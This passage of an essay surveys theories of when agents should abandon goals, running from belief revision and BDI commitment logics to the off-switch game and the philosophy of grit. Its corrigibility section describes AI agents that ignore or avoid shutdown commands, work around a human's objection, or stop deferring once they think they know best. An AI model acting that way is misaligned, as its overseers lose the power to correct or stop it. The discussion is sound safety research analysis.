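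For an agent with a failed plan, this is the difference between a plan that was always wrong and one that stopped working because the world changed. Suppose Junior learns at the gate that passengers to Moscow need a special permit. If the rule is ten years old, his plan could never have worked, and he should doubt the rest of the guidebook he relied on. If the government introduced the rule this morning, the plan was sound yesterday and the guidebook may be right about everything else. The government may also withdraw a rule it has just introduced in a hurry, so he has more reason to try again next week.

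An agent that treats every setback as a change in the world will be slow to learn from its failures. If Junior was unsure whether a machine worked and then finds it out of order, update leaves open the possibility that it worked until a moment ago. If he instead always assumed a static world, he would have to find another explanation for the ticket that the same machine sold him an hour earlier. *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change Part II* (Friedman and Halpern, 1994) concludes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

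Neither operation comes with a test for when to use it. Junior could ask whether other passengers boarded without a permit yesterday.

### Goals that last until there is a reason to drop them

AGM covers what Junior should believe after the refusal, but not whether he should still try to reach Moscow. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. He described them as partial plans that the agent has committed to carrying out. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque formalized parts of this theory in logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

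Their central idea is the *persistent goal*. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version, in which an agent has p as a persistent goal, relative to a reason q, if three things hold:

- The agent believes that p is false now.
- It wants p to be true at some point.
- It goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

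They call an agent fanatically committed if its goal has no reason q. A fanatical Junior flies to Moscow even after his host cancels the meeting, because he isn't there yet and can still get there. If his goal depends on the meeting taking place, he drops it as soon as he hears about the cancellation. The reason can also be a larger goal. Junior wants a ticket only because he wants to be in Moscow, so he should stop looking for one if he gives up the trip.

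When several agents share a goal, one of them may discover privately that it is impossible. In an example from Levesque and colleagues, one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the other man lives and drives off without saying so, he leaves the other driver behind, puzzled. Under their definition of a joint commitment, an agent that finds the goal impossible drops it but takes on the goal of making sure its partner knows. So if Junior's father has paid for the ticket and the consulate turns Junior down, Junior should make sure his father knows rather than just go home.

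Under the original theory, an agent can't intentionally retry an action it has just done, as Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992. The theory defined intending an action as having the persistent goal of having just done it, and an agent can't have a persistent goal that it believes it has already achieved. Junior could press the button on the ticket machine once, but he couldn't then intend to press it again. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) fixed this by attaching an expected outcome to each action. Junior then intends to press the button and get a ticket. If no ticket comes out, he hasn't achieved what he intended, and he stays committed to it unless he believes it is impossible.

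### Three degrees of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, used a similar logic to compare agents that give up more or less easily. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) They defined three strategies:

- An agent with *blind* commitment keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- An agent with *single-minded* commitment also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible.
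- An agent with *open-minded* commitment keeps the intention only as long as it still has the goal.

Suppose Junior intends to go to Moscow solely for a meeting. On Monday his host cancels the meeting. On Tuesday the consulate refuses him a visa and tells him the decision is final.

| Junior's commitment | After Monday | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Still going | Still going |
| Single-minded | Still going | Gives up |
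| Open-minded | Gives up | Has already given up |

If the consulate had refused him first, an open-minded Junior would have given up then too, because in Rao and Georgeff's logic an agent can have a goal only if it believes it can achieve that goal.

Because an agent must believe that it can achieve whatever it intends, a blindly committed Junior has to believe, as long as he intends to go, that he can still get there despite the refusal. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, though that belief may be false.

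They prove similar results for single-minded agents that continue to believe the goal is possible, and for open-minded agents that continue to have the goal. But they point out that an agent acting in the real world can't guarantee these conditions.

An agent can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. If Junior were like this, he could change his mind about going to Moscow, but once he had decided to fly there, he wouldn't reconsider flying as long as he thought it was possible. The paper leaves open when an agent should reconsider an intention.

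### Programs that give up when one plan fails

Working software often departs from these definitions. AgentSpeak, a widely cited programming language for BDI agents, gives each agent a library of plans with conditions for using them. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) points out that an AgentSpeak agent may drop a whole intention as soon as it can't take the next step, even if the blockage is temporary or another plan would work.

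In their example, an agent wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop for a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching her thirst, which is premature abandonment. An agent written in CANPLAN, an earlier language that Sardina and Padgham set out to improve, may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda, which is over-persistence. Single-minded commitment makes sense for quenching her thirst but is too strong for buying soda, which was only a means to that goal.

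In their revised language, the agent drops its current approach only if it has another that it can act on. So the thirsty agent buys water. If the shop had no water either, she would keep the plan to buy soda and wait, since dropping it would gain her nothing. Waiting helps when the blockage is temporary, but the agent also needs a way to stop waiting. The language therefore lets the programmer attach a failure condition to a goal, and the agent drops the goal when it believes that the condition holds.

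Other designs let an agent return to a goal more easily. In *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance make a lower-priority goal inactive, instead of dropping it permanently, when it conflicts with the agent's knowledge and other goals. In *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, an agent drops a goal it believes impossible but may take it up again if it later decides the belief was mistaken.

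### Revising beliefs and intentions together

Dropping one intention can undermine others. Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that an agent should keep its beliefs and intentions in linked databases and check that they fit together after every change. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham worked this out as a logic in 2010, and *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) developed it further.

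Van Zee and colleagues give the example of Bobby, a household robot that intends to buy food and then cook it. Bobby's belief that it will be able to cook depends on its intention to shop. They call this a *weak belief*, as opposed to a *strong belief* about what the world is like regardless of what Bobby intends. If Bobby learns that it doesn't have enough money for food, it must drop the intention to shop, then the belief that it will be able to cook, then the intention to cook.

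Bobby can intend an action without being sure that it will work, as long as it doesn't believe that the action's preconditions will fail. For example, it can plan a dinner on the assumption that the guests are coming, but should drop the plan if it learns that they aren't. Merely doubting an assumption is therefore not enough to make Bobby drop a plan.

A new strong belief can force Bobby to drop an intention, but adopting a new intention must not change its strong beliefs. So Bobby can't decide that it has more money just because it would like to buy more things. The theory also requires only that Bobby could carry out all its intentions together in some way, even one it should never choose. For example, if it can't afford both food and cleaning equipment, the two intentions may still be compatible because Bobby could rob a bank between the two purchases. Van Zee and colleagues discuss this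 as a complication.

Several sets of intentions may also fit the same beliefs. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent with $1,700 to spend on a laptop and a printer. It has chosen a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and the printer may cost up to $500, so it may not be able to afford both. The agent could give up either purchase, or it could keep both goals by switching to a Lenovo, which costs at most $1,000. Shapiro and colleagues prefer changing the means to dropping a goal, and they want the agent to change its means as little as possible.

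Sometimes there is no reason to prefer one repair over another. *Rational Revision of Group Intentions* (Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that each intend to do the same job and then learn that exactly one of them must do it. The paper's method returns both solutions, so someone still has to choose between them.

### How an agent comes to believe that a goal is impossible

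These theories specify precisely what an agent should do once it believes a goal is impossible, but they contain little about how much evidence should produce that belief. In AGM, revision begins when the agent receives a sentence to accept. Cohen and Levesque's agent drops its goal when it believes the goal will never be achieved, however it formed that belief. Shapiro and colleagues write that they are "agnostic on when and why" an agent should revise its intentions.

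The number of failures Junior needs before he gives up depends heavily on the missing standard. Suppose the ticket machine is his only way of getting to Moscow, and he can try it as often as he likes. As before, he gives it an 80 percent chance of being able to work, and each try at a working machine succeeds 30 percent of the time. These logics don't define belief by probability, but suppose that Junior believes whatever he considers at least 90 percent likely. After 11 failures, he believes that the machine will never work. If he requires 99 percent, it takes 17 failures. When he compared the likely gain from another try with its cost, he stopped after eight.

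Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps going until it believes that success is impossible, while Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent stops once it no longer believes that success is possible. An unsure agent would therefore continue under the first definition and stop under the second. With the 90 percent standard, a single-minded Junior would never try the machine, because he is only 80 percent sure that it can work.

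In *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024), Motamed, Alechina and colleagues replace impossibility with a probability threshold. Their agent may keep an intention only if some way of acting would achieve it with a probability greater than θ. In their example, Theo has $5 and wants to see an obscure band. He is at least 90 percent likely to get in if he goes to the ticket office, and at most 1 percent likely to receive a free ticket if he stays at home. Then the band becomes famous, and his chance at the ticket office falls to 1 percent too. He should now drop the intention if θ is 5 percent, but may keep it if θ is zero. The researchers leave the choice of θ to whoever applies the theory.

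A fixed θ also leaves out what is at stake. A 1 percent chance of a free ticket is worth having if Theo was going to stay at home anyway, but perhaps not if he has to queue all night for it.

*Plan-Based Intention Revision* (Amos-Binks and Young, 2018) offers a more definite test, designed for characters in computer-generated stories. In earlier systems, some "fairweather" characters dropped a goal at the first complication. Under this test, a character reconsiders at that point but gives up only if no plan would reach the goal from the situation it believes it is in. The result therefore depends on the character's beliefs. If Junior wrongly believes that the consulate never changes its decisions, he will find no plan that gets him to Moscow and will go home without appealing.

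## Evidence that the goal itself is mistaken

A refused visa is evidence that Junior can't reach Moscow, while a cancelled meeting is evidence that he has no reason to be there. If the consulate later reverses its decision, Junior should start packing again, unless his host has cancelled the meeting in the meantime.

According to Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, people set goals because they want some state of affairs and believe that adopting it as a goal makes it more likely to come about. Evidence can count against either the desire or the belief. In both cases the agent has a prima facie reason to reconsider the goal, meaning one that counts unless outweighed.

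The usefulness of a settled goal often outweighs evidence that the goal is mistaken. In one of Edvardsson Björnberg's examples, someone who has decided to submit a philosophy paper on Thursday stops considering whether to spend the week climbing in the mountains. The goal narrows her options, so she can plan. Goals also help people coordinate, because others can plan around them. She would lose most of these benefits if she reconsidered her goal each time the writing went badly.

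Baard (2015) argues in *Change of Plans?*, a paper on managing ecosystems, that doubts about whether a goal is achievable or desirable sometimes, but not always, require reconsidering it. In a doctoral thesis on long-term goals, Baard (2016) separates doubts raised by a surprising event from doubts raised by respectable people who disagree about means or values. How much to reconsider depends on whether the doubt is valid and whether it concerns the goal or only a means to it.

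### Unreachable, or not worth reaching

Proof that a goal is unreachable doesn't always refute it. Edvardsson Björnberg's standard for a rational goal is that the agent can achieve it or at least approach it. *Utopian Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg 2008) cautiously defends aims such as Sweden's Vision Zero for traffic safety against the complaints that they are too vague or too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive, or morally objectionable. Even if some people will always die on the roads, each death prevented is worth something. Junior's goal is different, because getting halfway to Moscow is worth nothing to him.

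Nor does unreachability show that a goal was worthless, though people who can't have something often decide that they never wanted it.

Evidence that a goal isn't worth pursuing can also appear while an agent is achieving it. Edvardsson Björnberg describes a police department that wants to solve more violent crimes. It adopts the subgoal of solving a higher percentage of sex crimes, and then the further subgoal of striking such cases off its list if they are still unsolved after three weeks. The department can easily do this, and its percentage will rise, but the evidence against this last subgoal is that achieving it doesn't help the department solve more violent crimes.

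Goals can also turn out to conflict. A man who wants an expensive couch may find that he can't afford both it and next month's rent. He can still buy the couch, and he may like it as much as ever, but it is no longer worth having if he would miss the rent.

An agent that knows the reason for its goal can check whether that reason still holds, as in Cohen and Levesque's logic. This is harder for an agent that works for someone else and knows only part of what that person wants. Its best evidence that the goal is mistaken may be the person's objection.

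### An objection as information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation as a game between a human and a robot that aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human; announce its intended action and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off; or switch itself off.

Suppose Junior's software assistant is about to buy him a non-refundable ticket to Moscow. Let u be what the trip is worth to him. Given what the assistant knows, u is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, perhaps because the meeting may no longer matter. Junior knows which value is correct.

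| What the assistant does | If the trip is worth +10 | If the trip is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Asks, and buys unless he objects | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Drops the trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth, on average, E[u] = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If Junior objects exactly when the trip would be bad for him, deferring to him is worth E[max(u, 0)] = 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deferring is never worth less than the better of the other two options, and it is worth more whenever the assistant thinks u could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers a decision's expected value.

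Now suppose Junior gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. He then approves a good trip with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. When e is exactly one third, an objection from Junior raises the probability of a bad trip from 0.2 to 0.33, and the expected value of going ahead falls to zero. If Junior errs more often than that, the assistant would still expect the trip to be good for him after he objected, so it does better not to ask.

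If e is one half, his answer is random and deferring is worth only 2. The assistant is just as uncertain about the trip as before, but it can no longer learn anything from his objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between a human switching the robot off for a reason and lightning switching it off by chance.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. The original paper assumes that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

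### An agent that is sure of its goal

Whether the assistant should stop when Junior objects also depends on how sure it was beforehand. In the following table, Junior answers wrongly one time in ten.

| Belief that the trip is good, before he objects | After he objects | Expected value of buying anyway | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.31 | −10.8 | Stop |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | −5.0 | Stop |
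| 0.99 | 0.92 | +7.5 | Buy |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | +10.0 | Buy |

The assistant in the last row learns nothing about the trip from Junior's objection, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 1. The assistant can only conclude that Junior has made a mistake. His refusal is then an obstacle to getting the ticket, like a broken ticket machine, and the assistant has a reason to work around it. For the assistant that started at 0.80, the same objection is good evidence that it should drop the goal.

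Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the general case, if a robot is certain what the human wants, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for people of limited rationality, where the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, as the coin toss shows.

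Sometimes an agent should override an objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off, because it has clear instructions and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is following them.

Programming an agent to be less certain than its evidence warrants also makes it less useful. Suppose Junior errs 40 percent of the time. The best policy is to buy the ticket without asking, which is worth 4. An assistant that wrongly thinks good and bad trips are equally likely would expect to lose 5 by buying and 1 by asking, so it would never book anything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

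It is an open question how often real systems have the right kind of uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals, but acknowledges rival views.

### When the uncertainty misses the mistake

The result depends on several assumptions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three of them: that the game is played once, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, and a corrigible agent is one that accepts correction.) If asking Junior costs more than 4, perhaps because he is asleep and the fare is about to rise, the assistant should buy without asking. If it books for him every month, it may learn his tastes so well that it reaches the 0.99 row of the table and stops listening to him.

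*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how differences in what the two sides know can have the same effect even when the human reasons perfectly. Suppose Junior's host cancels the meeting and then reinstates it in an email that only the assistant has seen. Junior objects to the trip, which is sensible given what he knows. If the assistant has no chance to forward him the email, it would serve him better by buying the ticket.

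Ryan Carey's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns an agent that is uncertain about the wrong thing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes games in which one action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and the alternative is worth 1. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the first action is worth either +2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes the first action is worth 2 + 52θ.

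The faulty agent doesn't know θ either, but it thinks the action is worth +2 or +54, and both are better than 1. So it takes the action whatever it learns about θ from the human's instructions. This loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can gain in the other cases. Carey then adds a shutdown command and tries several ways to make the agent obey it.

| Arrangement | What the faulty agent does when the human wants it to stop | Can the human come out ahead? |
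|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the command | No |
| Hard-coded obedience, with no way round it | Shuts down | Yes, by 0.9 on average |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the agent can avoid situations where the command works | Avoids them | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | No, because a sound agent shuts down too |
| As above, with a reward equal to what the agent would otherwise expect to earn | Shuts down if avoidance costs it a little, but not if avoidance gains it a little | Only in the first case |

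Carey's examples don't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's values are correct. But people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where something in the design has gone wrong. To be safe in Carey's sense through uncertainty alone, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far beyond what anyone can compute.

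An agent could check its own model by obeying the human for a trial period, testing whether it can predict the human's instructions, and deferring permanently if it can't. Carey shows how this could also fail. Suppose the agent represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human keeps choosing the good one, the agent counts each choice as a correct prediction, and when the trial ends, the agent performs the bad one.

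### Learning enough to stop deferring

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. Junior's assistant might instead block his veto, read his correspondence until it knows what the trip is worth, and then decide by itself. If the correspondence is conclusive and reading it doesn't reduce the payoff, this policy is worth 8. Deferring to Junior is worth 8 − 12e, or 6.8 if he errs one time in ten.

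*Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. An agent that defers because people know something it doesn't will usually do even better, by its own standards, if it first learns what they know. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can act on what it will learn.

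Trying to prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people would undermine its reason to defer. It defers only because it expects people's choices to reflect the true goal, and if they do, it can learn from them. Some uncertainty may remain anyway because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains, one action can be the best choice under two different goals. Suppose passengers to Moscow must use Terminal 4, while passengers to Berlin can use Terminal 4 or 5 equally well. If the assistant thought the two cities equally likely and sees Junior walk to Terminal 4, it can raise the probability of Moscow only to two thirds, even if he never makes mistakes.

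However, if no observation can reduce an agent's uncertainty, the agent acts on the expected value instead of deferring. In the first example, an assistant that could never find out whether the trip was worth +10 or −20 would buy the ticket, because the trip's expected value is 4.

An assistant that knows exactly what Junior wants does no harm by not asking, as *Problem of fully updated deference* accepts. The danger is an agent that has learned all it can and is still wrong because it never considered the truth as a possibility. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour and might accept correction on that, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. So this objection and Carey's are about the same weakness, which is that an objection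 can correct only the mistakes that the agent considers possible.

One reply is that partial deference is still worth having. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and expresses some hope that nearly corrigible behaviour would protect against the most catastrophic outcomes. The arithmetic partly supports this. If the bad trip were worth −200 instead of −20, the assistant that was 99 percent sure would stop when Junior objected, because even an 8 percent chance of that loss would outweigh the likely gain.

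Others make deference independent of the agent's uncertainty. Carey wants a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* treats deference and keeping the off switch working as separate objectives and ranks both above the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

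An agent built in one of these ways can stop without believing that its goal is mistaken. This helps when its beliefs are wrong, but a car hard-coded to stop on command would also obey the toddler. To learn what to do differently next time, the agent still needs to treat the objection as evidence.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

Evidence can also leave a goal without a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects. It can no longer tell which states of the world would satisfy its goal, even though it hasn't learned that the goal is impossible or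 worthless.

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. Programmers can avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. But a reading is only a proxy for what the programmers care about. An agent told to keep a thermometer at 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

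De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Let U assign a value to each state of the old model. The agent looks for a mapping φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average of U over the old states, weighted by their probabilities under φ.

To find φ, the agent also needs a mapping in the opposite direction. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action would do, and translates the prediction back. If the mappings are good, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The agent makes the same comparison starting from the old model, and also compares what each model predicts the agent's sensors will report. It chooses the two mappings that minimize the total mismatch, using Kullback–Leibler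 divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The first three columns below give the mapping that de Blanc's program found and the resulting values. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

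| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The other goal is harder because old square 3 was both the third from the left and the one next to the right-hand end, which are different squares in the longer corridor. The mapping favours the square next to the end. Whether that is correct depends on why anyone wanted the agent on square 3, and neither model contains that information.

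De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and presented it as a way to open the discussion. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and needs too much computation for large models. Even for the corridor, the program found several solutions that no small change could improve, and de Blanc reported the best of ten runs. The paper doesn't apply the method to the atoms.

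The method also returns the best mapping it can find, even if that mapping is very poor. The remaining mismatch would give the agent some warning, but de Blanc sets no limit above which the agent should stop trusting the translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a translation must reproduce the other model's descriptions exactly, so there may be no translation at all.

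An agent in that position could ask what the goal was for. If the programmers wanted the region kept at a certain temperature to make people there comfortable, the agent can return to that larger goal, and the people can still tell it whether they are cold.

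## Whether commitment may change how evidence is weighed

People often give up goals they value as much as ever. A graduate student who gets one journal rejection after another may leave academia, and others may say she lacked willpower. Morton and Paul (2019) suggest in *Grit* that in many such cases the person has lost confidence that further effort will succeed. They argue that grit, the capacity to persevere with a difficult long-term goal, depends partly on how people respond to evidence that they will fail.

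Temptation usually passes. A student who skips a week of writing because it is painful can start again when she feels better, so weakness of will doesn't explain why she would quit for good. An aspiring novelist may find rejection bearable, rarely feel tempted to avoid work, and still quit. Rejections hurt, but they are also evidence about whether she will succeed. Most successful novelists received many rejections, but so did a far larger number of people who never succeeded.

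Morton and Paul also cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker that used a spatial reasoning test on which men usually score higher than women. The difference nearly disappeared when participants had to answer every question, which suggests that low confidence had led some of them to give up on questions they could have answered. Giving up on a test question is very different from quitting a career, and Morton and Paul present their explanation as a conjecture.

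### Sour grapes

Doubts about success can also lead people to value a goal less. Philosophers call this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Morton and Paul's example, a PhD student gets negative feedback on her work and comes to doubt the value of scholarship. The feedback was evidence about her chances of success, not about whether scholarship is worthwhile.

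She has mistaken evidence against her plan for a refutation of her goal, so if her prospects improve later, she will see no reason to return to it. She could test her new opinion by asking whether she would still hold it if a journal had accepted her paper.

Wanting something less because it is out of reach can be reasonable. Morton and Paul note that people facing oppression may sometimes have good reason to adapt their preferences to what they can get, but they leave open when doing so is justified.

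### A higher threshold after committing

Suppose the student values a PhD at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. A career in law is worth 54 to her, allowing for the chance that it goes badly. She thinks she has a 60 percent chance of finishing the PhD, so staying is worth 60. After a bad term, her estimate falls to 50 percent, so staying is worth only 50 and law looks better. Morton and Paul argue that someone who switched whenever this happened would need a lot of luck to complete anything difficult, because most long projects look unpromising at some point.

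Refusing to reconsider wouldn't solve the problem, since quitting is often right. Their solution is to change how much evidence it takes to lower the estimate. The argument has five steps:

1. Everyone has some standard for how compelling new evidence must be before they change their mind. Morton and Paul call this an *evidential threshold*.
2. Evidence about whether someone will reach a distant goal is usually inconclusive, so more than one threshold is reasonable. (The view that the same evidence can support more than one rational belief is called *permissivism*.)
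3. Accuracy comes first, and it rules out any threshold that would let the student ignore compelling evidence.
4. Among the thresholds that remain, the better one is the one that helps her more with her other aims.
5. The capacity to persevere is useful to most people, so once she has committed to a goal, she should require stronger evidence before lowering her estimate of success.

The usefulness of optimism affects only how much evidence she needs before she revises her belief, and is never itself a reason to believe that she will succeed. In another of their examples, a student who hasn't chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous grade, because physics and political science would suit her just as well. Once she has chosen physics, one bad exam should no longer be enough to rule it out.

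Suppose, for example, that each setback is two thirds as likely for a student who will finish as for one who won't. An impartial observer revises the estimate of the student's chance of finishing after each setback, while the committed student waits until she has seen three and then takes them all into account.

| Setbacks so far | Observer's estimate that she will finish | Committed student's estimate |
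|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If law is worth 54, the observer would advise her to leave after one setback, but she leaves after three. The table is only an illustration, because Morton and Paul prefer to state their view using outright beliefs and don't work out the details for probabilities.

The student uses the first two setbacks to change how she works, and she keeps track of them. The higher threshold also makes her slower to respond to good news, but Morton and Paul think this does her little harm, because overconfident people are less likely to see how much practice they need.

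Committing to a hopeless goal doesn't make it reasonable to expect success. If an adult has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make that outcome reasonable to expect. The higher threshold applies only to new evidence, and the runner's past attempts were already conclusive.

It is hard to say how much optimism the evidence allows in cases that fall between these and the graduate student's. Paul and Morton admit in *Believing in Others* that they see no good way to specify it. This is a serious gap because it leaves no clear line between grit and over-persistence.

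There is also some doubt about what the threshold does. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) say in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that Morton and Paul don't clearly separate two ideas. One is that practical considerations break ties between beliefs that the evidence already permits. The other is that they change how much evidence a belief needs to be justified at all. The five steps above need only the first idea, which is weaker.

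### When setbacks cost more

The fifth step depends on perseverance being useful, which it may not be for some people. Morton and Paul describe a low-income student who stays in a class he is failing. He could lose his funding and, with no help from his parents, have to leave college. A richer student would lose much less from the same mistake. Someone with little money may therefore do better to stay alert to signs of failure even after committing.

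Discrimination can have a similar effect. The psychologist Claude Steele reports an adviser's account of Princeton students who were struggling in organic chemistry, a course in which a low grade could keep them out of medical school. Advisers suggested that they drop the course and retake it later or take it elsewhere. Most white and Asian students did so, while Black students more often stayed past the drop deadline and got a low grade. Steele suggests that they were working against a stereotype about their ability.

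This is an anecdote, but it illustrates the difference between a goal and a plan for reaching it. The students who dropped the course still aimed to become doctors and changed only their plan, while those who persisted with the plan put the goal at risk.

Morton and Paul conclude that the same act of perseverance could be rational for a privileged student and irrational for a poor one, though they say more research is needed. They therefore worry about schools that teach grit to disadvantaged children. They also treat high stakes as a reason to demand more evidence before concluding anything. The two claims fit together if the amount of evidence required depends on which mistake would be worse. A poor student who would be badly harmed by a failed attempt should need less evidence to conclude that he is failing, and more to conclude that he is safe.

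### The gambler and the graduate student

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, compares a graduate student who keeps trying to publish in a leading journal with a gambler who keeps trying to win the jackpot on a slot machine. Both are committed and their odds may be similar, yet it is easy to see the student as rational and hard to see the gambler that way. Marušić argues that the student's efforts make a difference to whether she succeeds, while the gambler can only put in another coin. On this view, her freedom to affect the outcome, rather than her commitment, justifies her perseverance.

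However, Morton and Paul's account can give the right answer about the gambler. A slot machine's odds are fixed, so people have little room to disagree reasonably about them, and no acceptable threshold would let him expect a jackpot. The student's odds are much less certain.

Marušić also objects that the account allows people more grit the less they thought about their chances beforehand, since the higher threshold applies only to evidence they haven't yet considered. This seems right, but thinking ahead makes people resilient in another way. A student who already knows that nearly every new author gets rejections, including those who later succeed, learns little about her chances from her first rejection, so she doesn't need the higher threshold.

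His other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a bookmaker asks the student why she will succeed where many others have failed. She can reply that the evidence is inconclusive. But if he asks why she takes the more hopeful view of it, the true answer is that that view helps her persevere, which is not evidence that she will succeed.

Marušić thinks an agent should treat setbacks as signs of how difficult her task is, not as a way to predict whether she will fail, and respond to them creatively. This is good advice when a paper needs rewriting. But as Morton and Paul argued against his earlier work, she often doesn't know whether success is up to her. She has to ask whether continued effort will be enough, and her setbacks are some of the best evidence she has.

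### People who have failed before

Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, discusses *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement. Someone with an addiction has a record of failed attempts to stop. Radoilska argues that this record is a kind of scarcity, so on Morton and Paul's account such people should stay alert to signs that they will fail again. This would make things worse, because people who keep looking for such signs will find plenty, despair, and relapse.

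One of Radoilska's fictional cases, based on clinical experience, is Peter, a former soldier who drinks to get to sleep after traumatic experiences in Afghanistan. He has concluded that he has no other way to cope. Radoilska thinks he gives his past failures too much weight and judges them by the wrong standard. Crashing on a frozen lake while under fire doesn't show that a driver can't drive, and a relapse in terrible circumstances is similarly weak evidence about what someone could do with better support.

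Morton and Paul could reply that their advice depends on what happens if the person gives up. The chemistry students had another route to medical school, but for Peter, giving up on sobriety means continuing to drink. Morton and Paul's reasoning therefore seems to favour a high threshold for him.

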